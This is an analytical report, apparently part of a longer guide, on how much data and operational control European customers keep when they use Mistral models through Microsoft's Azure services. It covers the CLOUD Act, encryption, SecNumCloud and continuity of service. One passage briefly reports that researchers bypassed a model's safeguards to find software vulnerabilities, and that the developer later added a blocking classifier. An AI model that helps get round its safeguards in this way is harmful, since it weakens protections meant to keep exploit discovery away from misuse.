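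Without Azure Local, the hospital would have to assemble the parts that Microsoft packages: sign-in, certificates, updates, document search and a supported combination of hardware and software. Open-source tools exist for all of these, but when an update to one breaks another, no single supplier is responsible. Azure Local reduces that risk, but it is a second large system to maintain underneath the model. It makes most sense for an organisation that already runs it or whose staff know Azure well. An organisation that wants a single model on a single server may find it simpler to do without Azure Local.

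OCR 4 has no such alternative by default, because its weights are not public. To read scanned documents offline with it, an organisation needs a contract with Mistral or an offer through Microsoft. If it can get neither, it could test Medium 3.5 or Large 4 on the scans, since both accept images, or use another developer's open-weight OCR model.

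## Control of data: location, access and legal compulsion

Control of data involves three protections that a customer can gain or lose separately. They concern location (where a supplier stores and processes the data), access (who is technically able to read it) and legal compulsion (whom a court or government can order to produce it). Microsoft offers commitments on location and tools that limit access, but as an American company, it cannot promise that American authorities will never order it to hand over a customer's data.

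### Why location is not enough

A hospital in Lyon could have any one of these protections without the other two:

- It keeps patients' letters in a Microsoft data centre in France. The letters stay in the country, but Microsoft is technically able to read them, and an American court can order Microsoft to produce them.
- It encrypts a backup, keeps the only key and stores the file with Microsoft in Virginia. Microsoft cannot read the backup, but the file is outside Europe, and a court can still order Microsoft to hand over the encrypted version.
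- It hires a company in Singapore that has no ties to the United States. American courts have no practical hold over the company, but the letters have left Europe and the company's staff can read them.

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the EU and EFTA. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Microsoft had completed the boundary in 2025, according to the official record of the hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

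Data Guardian, a newer tool, controls access. Microsoft introduced it in June 2025 in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, with a plan for Microsoft staff living in Europe to approve and monitor every remote login by its engineers to systems holding European data. By October 2026 the plan had changed. Stanciuc reported that an outside European partner would oversee the logins and that a separate ledger would record them in a way that reveals tampering. An outside partner is a stronger check than Microsoft's own employees, particularly if it can refuse logins as well as watch them. But neither the boundary nor the tool changes which courts can give Microsoft orders.

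### The CLOUD Act

The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) in March 2018, when the Supreme Court was about to decide whether a warrant could make Microsoft hand over emails it stored in Ireland. The Act settled the question in the government's favour, and the Court dropped the case as moot that April, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

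The central provision, the United States Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), requires companies that provide electronic communication or "remote computing" services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. American law defines remote computing as storage or processing offered to the public over a network, which very probably includes running an AI model in Azure.

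The law firm Skadden (2019) concluded that the Act binds all email and cloud storage providers with operations in the United States, including foreign companies. In *Rapport n° 199*, written for the French Senate's law committee, Richard (2025) adds that it covers data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries. A French bank therefore gains little protection from the Act by signing with one of Microsoft's European subsidiaries.

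Control matters more than location under this test, as Swire (2020) emphasised in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*. But an earlier version of the article, *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019), points out that the Act never defines "possession, custody, or control". In other kinds of litigation, some American courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, while others have asked whether it could obtain one in practice. The difference would matter if Microsoft sold a service that another company ran.

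The Act does not give American authorities free access to Microsoft's servers. To get the content of communications, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. Microsoft can challenge a warrant on several grounds:

- The warrant is invalid or too broad.
- Microsoft does not possess or control the data.
- Disclosure would break another country's law.

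The last ground is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's special procedure for such conflicts covers only countries that have signed an executive agreement with the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice presents these agreements as a way for trusted partners to obtain evidence from each other's companies. Without an agreement, Microsoft must rely on comity, an older principle under which a judge weighs the interests of both countries and may still decide in favour of the United States.

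Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft's European contracts commit it to obeying EU law without exception, and that the company must meet its obligations in every country where it operates. If an American judge upheld an order that Article 48 did not allow, Microsoft could not obey both the order and EU law.

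This risk does not in itself make using Microsoft unlawful. The European Commission accepts transfers of personal data to American companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework, including Microsoft. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier frameworks, in 2015 and 2020. According to Richard, a first challenge to the current one failed in September 2025.

### Intelligence powers and stored requests

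American intelligence agencies have separate powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without an individual warrant, even if the servers are abroad. Executive Order 12333 authorises them to gather intelligence outside the United States by technical means, including in bulk. An agency that intercepts data this way may not need to ask the provider, so only technical protection such as encryption would help.

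The data an order could yield also depends on what Microsoft has kept. A CLOUD Act warrant covers records that exist when Microsoft receives it, and a Mistral model in Foundry stores nothing between requests. An investigator would therefore look for conversation histories, uploaded files and any text that Microsoft had set aside for abuse review. The Lyon hospital could leave very little to find by sending each letter as a separate request, turning off the optional storage and obtaining an exemption from human review.

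A short retention period is probably the cheapest protection available in the managed service, but it helps less against an intelligence agency, because Section 702 can require a provider to keep supplying a target's communications as they arrive. A bank that handles payments for foreign governments has more reason to worry about this than a hospital writing discharge letters.

### Microsoft's testimony in the French parliament

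On 10 June 2025, two Microsoft France executives appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft handles through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies.

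The inquiry asked Carniaux, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French authorities' consent. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, All About Industries reported. ActuIA also quoted the statement "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reported that the two executives said Microsoft would challenge American demands for European data.

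Carniaux declined to rule out that American authorities could legally compel disclosure of European data, and any honest lawyer for a company bound by the CLOUD Act would have had to do the same. Some headlines wrongly treated this as an admission that the authorities were already reading such data. Buyers cannot infer from his answer how often such disclosures happen.

De Bilbao, also under oath, said in May 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations and had "one case in the last three years" involving private companies. She did not say which country the company was in or which law the authorities had used. She offered to send the inquiry the transparency report that Microsoft publishes on the demands it receives.

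Disclosure appears to be rare based on these figures, but secrecy limits what can be concluded from them. A Google representative at the same hearing said American law stops the company from giving exact FISA numbers, so it reports broad ranges such as 0 to 500. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry and had brought the failed court challenge to the Data Privacy Framework, doubted that companies could give exact totals if some demands were secret. His doubt is reasonable, but it is not evidence of hidden disclosures.

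The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pressed the companies on what they would do if a judge upheld a demand and they had no appeals left. De Bilbao repeated that Microsoft contests demands in court, said it had won a case over a FISA order, and offered to answer in more detail in writing. She did not say whether Microsoft would comply. Chatelain took this to mean that it would, which matches what Carniaux had said a year earlier.

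De Bilbao also argued that legal and technical obstacles reduce the chance of disclosure almost to zero. She named three situations in which Microsoft could not supply a customer's data: the customer holds the encryption keys, the customer uses confidential computing, or the data is in a cloud with the French SecNumCloud certification. Microsoft still runs the service in the first two situations, but not in the third.

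### Does a European model protect the customer?

Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, presented the July agreement as an answer to European companies' fear of losing control of their data. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, objected the same day that "sovereign" has a precise meaning in France and that the agreement does not meet it. The case for legal protection has to run roughly like this:

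1. Mistral is a French company.
2. American authorities cannot compel a French company to produce data that it holds in Europe.
3. A customer that uses a Mistral model entrusts its data to Mistral alone.
4. American authorities therefore cannot compel anyone to produce the data.

Mistral may be subject to American court orders even though it is French. Skadden reads the law as also applying to foreign providers with operations in the United States, and Richard extends it to foreign companies with American customers. Richard's version is probably too broad as a general rule, because an American court would first have to establish jurisdiction over the company, and a few sales might not be enough. Still, Mistral does business with Americans, and it has used Google's cloud in the United States to process some personal data. Authorities could order Google directly to hand over that data.

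In Foundry, Microsoft runs Mistral's model on machines that Microsoft controls, and Mistral does not receive the customer's requests. The argument therefore fails more clearly when it assumes that Mistral alone holds the data. An American order to Microsoft would have the same force as if the model came from OpenAI, because the developer's nationality does not affect who holds the text the model processes.

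When a customer chooses Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, Mistral, a French company, runs the model and receives the data. But Microsoft's software still handles the same text on its way to and from Mistral, and an American order could cover whatever Copilot Studio has stored.

A customer that uses Mistral's own service without any Microsoft product has a better claim to protection from American orders, but it remains subject to European ones. The EU adopted rules in 2023 that let an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data is stored. Most European banks and hospitals will accept this, since they are already subject to European courts.

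### Customer-held keys

Microsoft's strongest reply is that if it holds only an encrypted file and the customer has the key, it can obey an order for the data without revealing anything useful. The CLOUD Act gives American authorities no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

Since October 2026, customers have been able to keep the master key on hardware they own, according to Stanciuc. Such systems generally work in four steps:

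1. The storage service encrypts each file with its own data key.
2. It encrypts that data key with the customer's master key, which never leaves the customer's device.
3. When an application needs the file, the service asks the device to unlock the data key.
4. The service decrypts the file and gives the text to the application.

The customer can record each request to unlock files and refuse further requests. But by the end of the fourth step, Microsoft's machine has the text in readable form. A language model needs readable text to summarise a letter, so this protection ends before the model processes it.

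Live requests benefit even less from the master key. The Lyon hospital's software encrypts a letter before sending it over the internet, and Microsoft's endpoint decrypts it on arrival. Neither step uses the master key, which protects the hospital's stored files and conversation histories. Those may be most of what a warrant would seek, but they don't include the text that the model is processing.

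France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told Richard that encryption, anonymisation and splitting up data do not adequately protect it against foreign law, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud as well. Keeping the key on the customer's own hardware addresses that objection, but the model still needs readable text.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a machine is using it. The processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it and blocks all outside access, including by the machine's administrators. Before the customer sends any data, the chip produces a signed measurement of the software inside, a step called attestation. The customer's system checks the measurement against the version it has approved and releases the decryption key only if they match.

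For a large language model, the GPU must offer the same protection, because its memory holds both the weights and the text. Everything else that reads the text must also be inside the protected area, or it could copy the letters into an unprotected log. In Foundry, this includes the content filter and the abuse-detection software.

The customer also has to trust the chipmakers, and the leading ones, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas, although many attacks need physical access to the machine. The software is a more ordinary weakness, because if Microsoft writes it and the hospital automatically approves every update, Microsoft could in principle add a function that copies the text out. Attestation helps against this only if someone independent examines each version.

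There is no public sign that Foundry's managed service runs Mistral's models this way. A customer that wants the protection should ask Microsoft for the attestation evidence for the exact model and deployment. A technically skilled bank might instead rent confidential machines in Azure and run an open-weight model on them itself, which would let it choose all the software that reads its data.

Microsoft also made confidential virtual machines generally available on Azure Local in November 2026, as InfoQ reported. On Azure Local, they mainly protect against people at the customer's own site, such as a contractor who maintains the servers.

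### Azure work in Mistral's French data centres

Dastin reported for Reuters in July that Azure customers would be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, as an alternative to infrastructure under American control. To judge that description, a buyer needs to know who operates the machines, who can decrypt the data and who signs the contract. Three arrangements are possible:

| Arrangement | Who operates the machines and can decrypt the data | Who signs the customer's contract | Exposure to an American order |
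|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft runs Azure in Mistral's building | Microsoft | Microsoft | The same as in Microsoft's own data centres |
| Mistral runs the service and Microsoft sells it | Mistral | Microsoft | Depends on whether Microsoft can obtain the data from Mistral |
| Mistral runs and sells the service | Mistral | Mistral | Depends on Mistral's ties to the United States |

The public evidence best fits Microsoft running Azure in Mistral's data center. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA* describes Mistral as a supplier of GPU capacity to Microsoft, and the July press release said Microsoft would use the capacity to deliver its own cloud and AI services. An Azure customer's contract is normally with Microsoft. If Microsoft also administers the machines and can decrypt the data, the customer still depends on an American cloud provider, even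 though a French company hosts the machines.

Neither company has published the operating arrangements, so Mistral may have a larger role. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that the same American law can have very different results depending on a cloud's design. In one of its three models, the "data trust", one company supplies the cloud while another controls access to the customers' data. If Mistral held the keys and could refuse Microsoft's requests, Microsoft would have a serious argument that it did not control the data.

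The contract between Microsoft and Mistral would then matter as much as the technology. If it gave Microsoft the right to demand customers' data for support or billing, an American court might treat that right as control. The phrase "alternative to US-controlled infrastructure" describes only who owns the building, so a bank considering these sites should ask both companies to confirm in writing whether Microsoft's staff can log in, whether Mistral can stop them, and which company would answer a warrant.

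### Disconnected Azure Local

Ducellier (2026) judged in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* that the new AI features of Azure Local are useful for keeping systems running but do not settle the question of exposure to American law. He named Bleu, a French cloud that uses Microsoft's technology, as the only sovereign option. His article appeared in the French trade journal LeMagIT on 21 October 2026, the day after Microsoft announced the features in Paris.

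This judgement is sound for a connected system. The hospital's letters stay on its own servers, but Azure receives management data and can deliver software to those servers. Although Microsoft does not possess the letters, a court might ask whether remote administration gives the company a practical way to get them. That would depend on the permissions the hospital has granted, which its technical staff can restrict and record.

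A fully disconnected system is much harder for an American order to reach, because Microsoft has no copy of the letters, no key and no connection through which to collect them. Supplying the software does not by itself give Microsoft possession, custody or control of the data the hospital processes with it. A CLOUD Act warrant served on Microsoft would produce the hospital's purchase records and perhaps some correspondence.

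American authorities still have some possible routes to the data. If the hospital's staff send logs to Microsoft for support, anything in those logs is in Microsoft's possession. The authorities might also try to make Microsoft tamper with an update before the hospital imports it. That would be far more aggressive than asking for stored data, and the CLOUD Act does not provide for it, but a defence contractor would still want to inspect each update. If a bank has a branch in New York, American authorities can send an order straight to the bank, whichever supplier it uses.

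Ducellier's conclusion is therefore too strong if "exposure" means the risk that Microsoft hands over the customer's data. It is easier to defend if "exposure" includes dependence on an American company for licences and updates, or if "sovereign" means a service that meets ANSSI's criteria.

### SecNumCloud and Bleu

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. Richard describes some 360 rules that a provider must meet as a whole, covering technology, organisation and law. Only the qualified provider may work on the systems behind the service, and it must strictly control its own employees' access. Version 3.2 added tests of ownership and location to protect customers from foreign law:

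- The provider's head office must be in the EU.
- No single non-EU entity may hold more than 24% of its capital and voting rights.
- Non-EU entities together may hold no more than 39%.
- Most administration and maintenance must take place in Europe.

Microsoft cannot pass these tests itself, even with data centres in France, but it can supply technology to a company that does. The telecoms operator Orange and the consultancy Capgemini created Bleu for this purpose. De Bilbao said that Bleu is a French company in which Microsoft has no shares or operational control, and that Bleu's services have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud.

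If this is right, Bleu protects customers' data from American legal compulsion better than any of Microsoft's own cloud services. An American court could order Microsoft to produce a Bleu customer's data, but Microsoft would have neither the data nor the power to make Bleu supply it. American authorities would have to approach Bleu, its owners Orange and Capgemini, or the French courts. Both owners do business abroad, which may give American authorities some leverage, but getting Bleu's data through a shareholder would be much harder than ordering Microsoft to search its own servers.

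According to *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026), Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. A generally available service may still lack SecNumCloud qualification from ANSSI. In May, a Google representative called S3NS, a rival French cloud run by the defence company Thales with Google's technology, the only SecNumCloud offer on the scale of the large American providers. That suggests Bleu had not yet qualified. ANSSI qualifies particular services rather than everything a company sells, so a buyer should check ANSSI's current list for each service it needs.

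Richard cites an estimate by the French national audit office that qualified services, which provide the extra protection, cost 25% to 40% more than unqualified ones from the same provider. French law requires this level of protection for certain sensitive data of state bodies and their operators, and other organisations may choose it.

There is no public sign that Bleu offers Medium 3.5, OCR 4 or Large 4. Models in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue are not automatically available in Bleu's. A French hospital that wants both a Mistral model and SecNumCloud protection could rent GPU machines from a qualified provider, if one has enough of them, and install Large 4's open weights itself.

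## Control of operations: interruption, updates and leaving

Control of operations means being able to keep a system running, decide when it changes, and move it elsewhere. A customer can protect its data completely and still be unable to do any of these. Suppose a supplier runs a model for the Lyon hospital on confidential hardware in France, and only the hospital holds the key, so nobody at the supplier can read a patient's letter. The supplier can still close the account, replace the model with one that summarises letters differently, or refuse to hand over the version it tuned for the hospital. Encryption doesn't prevent these actions because the supplier can take them without reading the data.

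### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both versions for all customers, Americans included, and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

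The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The pause lasted about two and a half weeks. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Euronews reported in September that the EU had waited much longer for Anthropic's most powerful model (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

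Customers who used Fable 5 through Microsoft Foundry also lost access, although the order was addressed to Anthropic. Anthropic restored its own services before it reconnected Foundry, so these customers had to wait longer. A catalogue of models from many developers makes it easier to switch models, but Microsoft cannot keep a model available if its developer has to withdraw it.

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

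There are good reasons to doubt that the law reaches that far. For foreign nationals inside the United States, an export requires the "release" of a technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who prompts the model and gets an answer never sees its weights or source code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its letter cited a provision on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later.

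Washington would have a stronger legal argument for blocking the delivery of an American developer's closed model to a server in Lyon than for blocking access over the internet, because delivering the model means transferring the weights, which are the technology itself. Mistral's open weights largely avoid this problem because a French company publishes them and the American rules exempt software that is already widely available.

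### Who the order was aimed at, and how customers responded

Latombe, the French MP who had chaired the parliamentary inquiry, called the order a "kill switch" and proof that Washington was willing to cut off digital services to Europe. Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the government apparently wanted the models offline for everyone. He wrote that it first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, then used export law because it had no other power it could use immediately. His explanation fits the facts better, since American users lost access too. However, a hospital whose software stops working is affected in much the same way whatever the motive.

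European officials drew a similar conclusion. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

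Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every application that used the two models, directly or through another supplier's product, and to disable or redirect it. It also advised them to record which substitute they used and to check whether it needed its own validation. A bank could redirect a request in minutes but then need weeks to establish that the new model was good enough.

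Some large companies had already prepared. *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* (Marchandon) reported that Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Others had no substitute ready, Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026). The same article cited a survey in which 43% of British organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

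The practical damage was probably modest. According to Fortune (2026), the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. But the two models had been on the market for only three days, so few customers can have built anything essential on them, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Customers would have found it much harder to cope with an order covering those older models.

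### "Continuous and assured access"

Three weeks after the pause ended, Brad Smith offered the Mistral deal as an answer to this kind of risk. By putting Mistral's models on Azure Local and on Mistral's own computing capacity, he told Dastin, the companies could combine American and European technology in a way that provides "continuous and assured access". He did not mention Microsoft's own data centres, where most Foundry customers' requests go, or Copilot Studio. Even for the two settings he named, the claim depends on several assumptions:

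- Nobody can recall a model once the customer has a copy.
- The software around the model keeps working without Microsoft.
- Mistral's data centres could keep serving Azure customers if Microsoft had to stop.
- Mistral and its customers can keep buying chips.

Once a hospital has Large 4's weights on its own disks, Mistral has no technical means of deleting them, and they would still work if Mistral went bankrupt. A large bank's right to keep using its copy of Medium 3.5 is less secure because it depends on a commercial licence, and use of OCR 4 depends entirely on a contract.

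The software is a weaker point because Azure Local is Microsoft's product, and a customer cut off from Microsoft would get no more security updates or technical support. The model would keep running, but if someone later discovered a serious flaw in Azure Local, the hospital would have to accept the risk, isolate the system or move the model to other software. Moving is realistic for an open-weight model, since the hospital could run it on Linux with the open-source engine vLLM. The hospital would need staff who had tried this beforehand, and possibly spare servers to keep the old system running during the move.

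Mistral's data centres offer less assurance than Smith's phrase implies. If Microsoft runs Azure on machines there, as the public evidence suggests, an order to Microsoft would stop the Azure service even though Mistral owns the site. The GPUs would still work, and Mistral could offer customers its own service on them. But a customer would need a contract with Mistral, an application that worked with Mistral's service, and a copy of its data outside Azure, none of which comes automatically with an Azure subscription.

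As Dastin pointed out, the Nvidia chips in Mistral's data centres are American-designed. An export ban could stop deliveries of new chips and spare parts, and perhaps updates to the software that runs them, but it would not disable chips already in Europe, which can work for years. The hospital with one server might not notice until a GPU failed, but Mistral would notice much sooner because its plan for one gigawatt of capacity by 2030 depends on years of further deliveries.

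Ana Paula Assis, a senior vice-president at IBM, told Reuters in June that sovereignty is about having control where it matters, not about where the technology comes from. As an American supplier, IBM has an interest in that view, but the view is a reasonable guide here. A hospital cannot replace Nvidia, but it can keep a spare GPU, a copy of the model's weights and a second way to run the model.

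Smith's claim is therefore strongest for an open-weight model on a fully disconnected system, where access could continue for years without Microsoft. It is much weaker for Azure services in Mistral's buildings.

### What would stop, and when

Suppose an order forced Microsoft to suspend the Lyon hospital tomorrow. Microsoft publishes no timetable for such an event, but the way each product works suggests the following:

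| Where the model runs | On the first day | Over the next month | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Requests fail, and stored files may become unreachable | No service | No service |
| Copilot Studio | Agents stop, even those using Mistral's servers | No service | No service |
| Azure Local, connected | The model keeps running, but administration through Azure stops | Cached sign-ins expire, and updates stop | Restrictions on new virtual machines, and growing security risks |
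| Azure Local, fully disconnected | Nothing changes | No updates or support | Risks from old software, expired licences and failed hardware |
| The hospital's own Linux servers | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Ordinary maintenance |

In Copilot Studio, Mistral could still run Medium 3.5, but the hospital's agents could not reach it because Microsoft's software handles every step around the model. The hospital could sign up with Mistral directly, but it would then have to rebuild the agents.

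A connected Azure Local system would fail more slowly. Microsoft has normally required these systems to contact Azure at least once every 30 days. If a system misses that deadline, its existing virtual machines keep running, but staff cannot create new ones. The hospital could manage like this until a failure forced it to rebuild part of the system.

An order against Mistral would stop Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, which depends on Mistral's service, but the copies of Mistral's models that Microsoft hosts in Foundry might continue for a time. A customer that wants to prepare for an order against either company needs a copy that neither company runs.

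### The European Digital Commitments

Microsoft had made promises about such orders long before the Mistral deal. Smith presented its European Digital Commitments in Brussels on 30 April 2025, and in the July 2026 press release he described the Mistral partnership as honouring them. Several concern continuity of service:

- **European oversight.** A board consisting only of European nationals, operating under European law, would oversee Microsoft's European data centre operations.
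- **Legal action.** If any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, the company would promptly contest the order by all available legal means, including in court.
- **Arrangements with partners.** If it lost, it would put business continuity arrangements in place, according to Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*. ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands* reported that European companies would keep services running if a court required Microsoft to suspend them.
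- **A backup of the code.** Microsoft would store copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal rights to use it.

Microsoft said it would write its promise of legal action into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, to make it binding. A speech or blog post does not give a private bank or hospital the same protection, so it should ask for the same clause in its own contract. It should also check whether the clause covers sanctions against a single customer, because a promise about orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe" may not.

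Microsoft has promised by contract to challenge government demands for customers' data (Kroet, 2025), but that promise does not oblige the company to keep a service running.

Even where Microsoft's promise of legal action is binding, it commits the company only to challenging an order in court. Microsoft could lose, and it has not promised to ignore the order in the meantime. In June, Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of receiving the order, and the lawsuit came eleven days later. If Microsoft received a similar order, European customers would be without the service during the case unless a judge quickly suspended the order.

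The source code backup in Switzerland could be valuable in a long dispute, but The Stack noted that Smith did not specify which code he meant. To run a cloud service, a partner would also need working data centres, the tools that turn the code into running software, the security keys, and engineers who can operate the system. Customers would want to know how often Microsoft updates the copies and whether anyone has tried to run a service from them.

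Export law could also interfere with this plan. The Commerce Department's rules treat source code as the classic example of controlled technology, so an order might forbid Microsoft to give its partners access when they needed it. The plan would be stronger if the partners already had the legal rights and a tested copy, but Microsoft's announcement used the future tense for both.

*Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"* (Borghem, 2025) argued that the commitments gave the appearance of meaningful action without solving the real problems, and that some repackaged old news. Borghem advises Cleura, a European cloud provider that competes with Microsoft, so customers should allow for its interest. His main complaint is still fair on continuity, because Microsoft would still be subject to an American order. The commitments are better than having no plan, though, and an order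 to suspend all of Microsoft's European cloud is unlikely because it would also do enormous damage to American business.

### Retired models and changed versions

A hospital is much more likely to lose a model because the supplier retires it. Suppliers withdraw old models to free GPUs for new ones. They usually begin by advising customers against starting new projects on the model, then block new deployments, and finally shut the model down, after which requests return an error. The customer has until the shutdown to choose a replacement, test it and get it approved.

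That time can be short compared with the approval process in a regulated industry. A bank that began testing Medium 3.5 in July and needed six months to approve it would finish in January 2027. Mistral has already deprecated the model, so the bank should ask Microsoft for the retirement date in Foundry before it starts testing.

A model can also change while keeping its name. Some names are aliases that always point to the newest version, such as "OCR 4 (latest)" in Foundry. A customer can avoid this by choosing a fixed version where the supplier offers one, but Microsoft may still replace preview models.

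A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't, because the supplier can also change the software around it. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests, which then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A software team could get a different answer to the same question than it had in June. Anthropic announced this change and notifies users when it blocks a request. If a supplier doesn't disclose such a change, customers have to detect it from the results.

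The best defence is to run the same test cases regularly and compare the answers. This takes many cases. If a change doubles a model's error rate from 2% to 4%, a test of 100 cases would show about two extra errors, which could easily be chance. A test of 2,000 would show about 40.

The hospital decides when to replace a model that runs on its own servers. It can keep the version its doctors approved for as long as the hardware lasts, and test a successor alongside it before switching. It should also treat changes to the engine, the GPU drivers and the quantisation as changes to the system, since any of them can slightly alter the answers.

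A fixed copy of the model also keeps its faults. The hospital's model will lack information about any drug approved after its training, although the software can supply current guidelines with each request. Someone at the hospital has to decide when keeping the old model has become riskier than updating it. With a cloud service, the supplier would force that decision on the hospital.

### What a customer can take when it leaves

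The model is often the easiest part of an application to move, particularly if it is open-weight. A bank that leaves Foundry can find Large 4 elsewhere or run it itself. The parts that connect the model to the bank's work are harder to take along:

| Part of the application | What happens when the customer leaves Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Documents, instructions, training examples and test cases | The customer can take them |
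| Large 4 | The same weights are available elsewhere |
| Medium 3.5 | A large company needs a commercial licence or another host |
| OCR 4 | The customer needs a contract with Mistral or another seller |
| A model the customer tuned on its own machines | The customer can take the tuned weights, if the licence allows |
| A model tuned in Foundry's managed service | The weights stay, and the customer must tune again elsewhere |
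| Programs that send requests in OpenAI's format | Small changes and new tests |
| Agents and connectors | The instructions move, but staff must rebuild most of the rest |
| Filters, access rules and monitoring | Staff must set them up again |

The instructions for the bank's mortgage agent in Copilot Studio are ordinary text, and the loan records are in the bank's own database. But Microsoft's software controls when the agent searches for a policy, how it signs in to the loan database and what happens if the search fails. To move the agent to another platform, the bank would have to rebuild each of these steps and check that employees could not see records that the old system had hidden from them.

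The bank would also be unable to compare the new system with the old one unless it had exported its monitoring records. If the old agent answered 96% of questions correctly, for example, the bank would need the questions as well as the score, so that it could test the replacement on the same questions.

Moving between Foundry and Azure Local should be easier, but while this lets the bank choose where to run its application, the bank still depends on Microsoft. An application is much easier to move to a different supplier if it is written from the start in a widely used format and the bank's own code controls the steps, though it takes more work to build.

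### The EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a legal right to move to another provider or to their own servers. The contract may require at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete its part of the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move, then give the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

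Suppliers may currently charge a departing customer no more than their own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all, including for transferring the data out. They may still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a bank that leaves Azure partway through a three-year commitment could face a large bill even if the transfer is free.

The Act covers the data a customer puts into a service and the data generated by the customer's use of it, but not the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets. A bank can therefore demand its documents and stored conversations, but not the software that runs Copilot Studio. A model tuned in Foundry is harder to classify, because its weights combine the bank's examples with Mistral's work. The supplier would have a weaker case for withholding a tuned version of Large 4, whose original weights anyone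 can download, than a tuned version of a proprietary model.

The supplier's duties also depend on the type of service. If the customer rents basic computing, such as virtual machines, the supplier must take reasonable steps to help it get comparable results from the new provider. For platforms such as Foundry and finished software such as Copilot Studio, the main duties are to offer open interfaces and export data in a common, machine-readable format. The bank would receive usable files, but no working copy of its mortgage agent. The switching rules also exempt test versions that a supplier provides for a limited time, so they may not cover Large 4 while it remains in preview.

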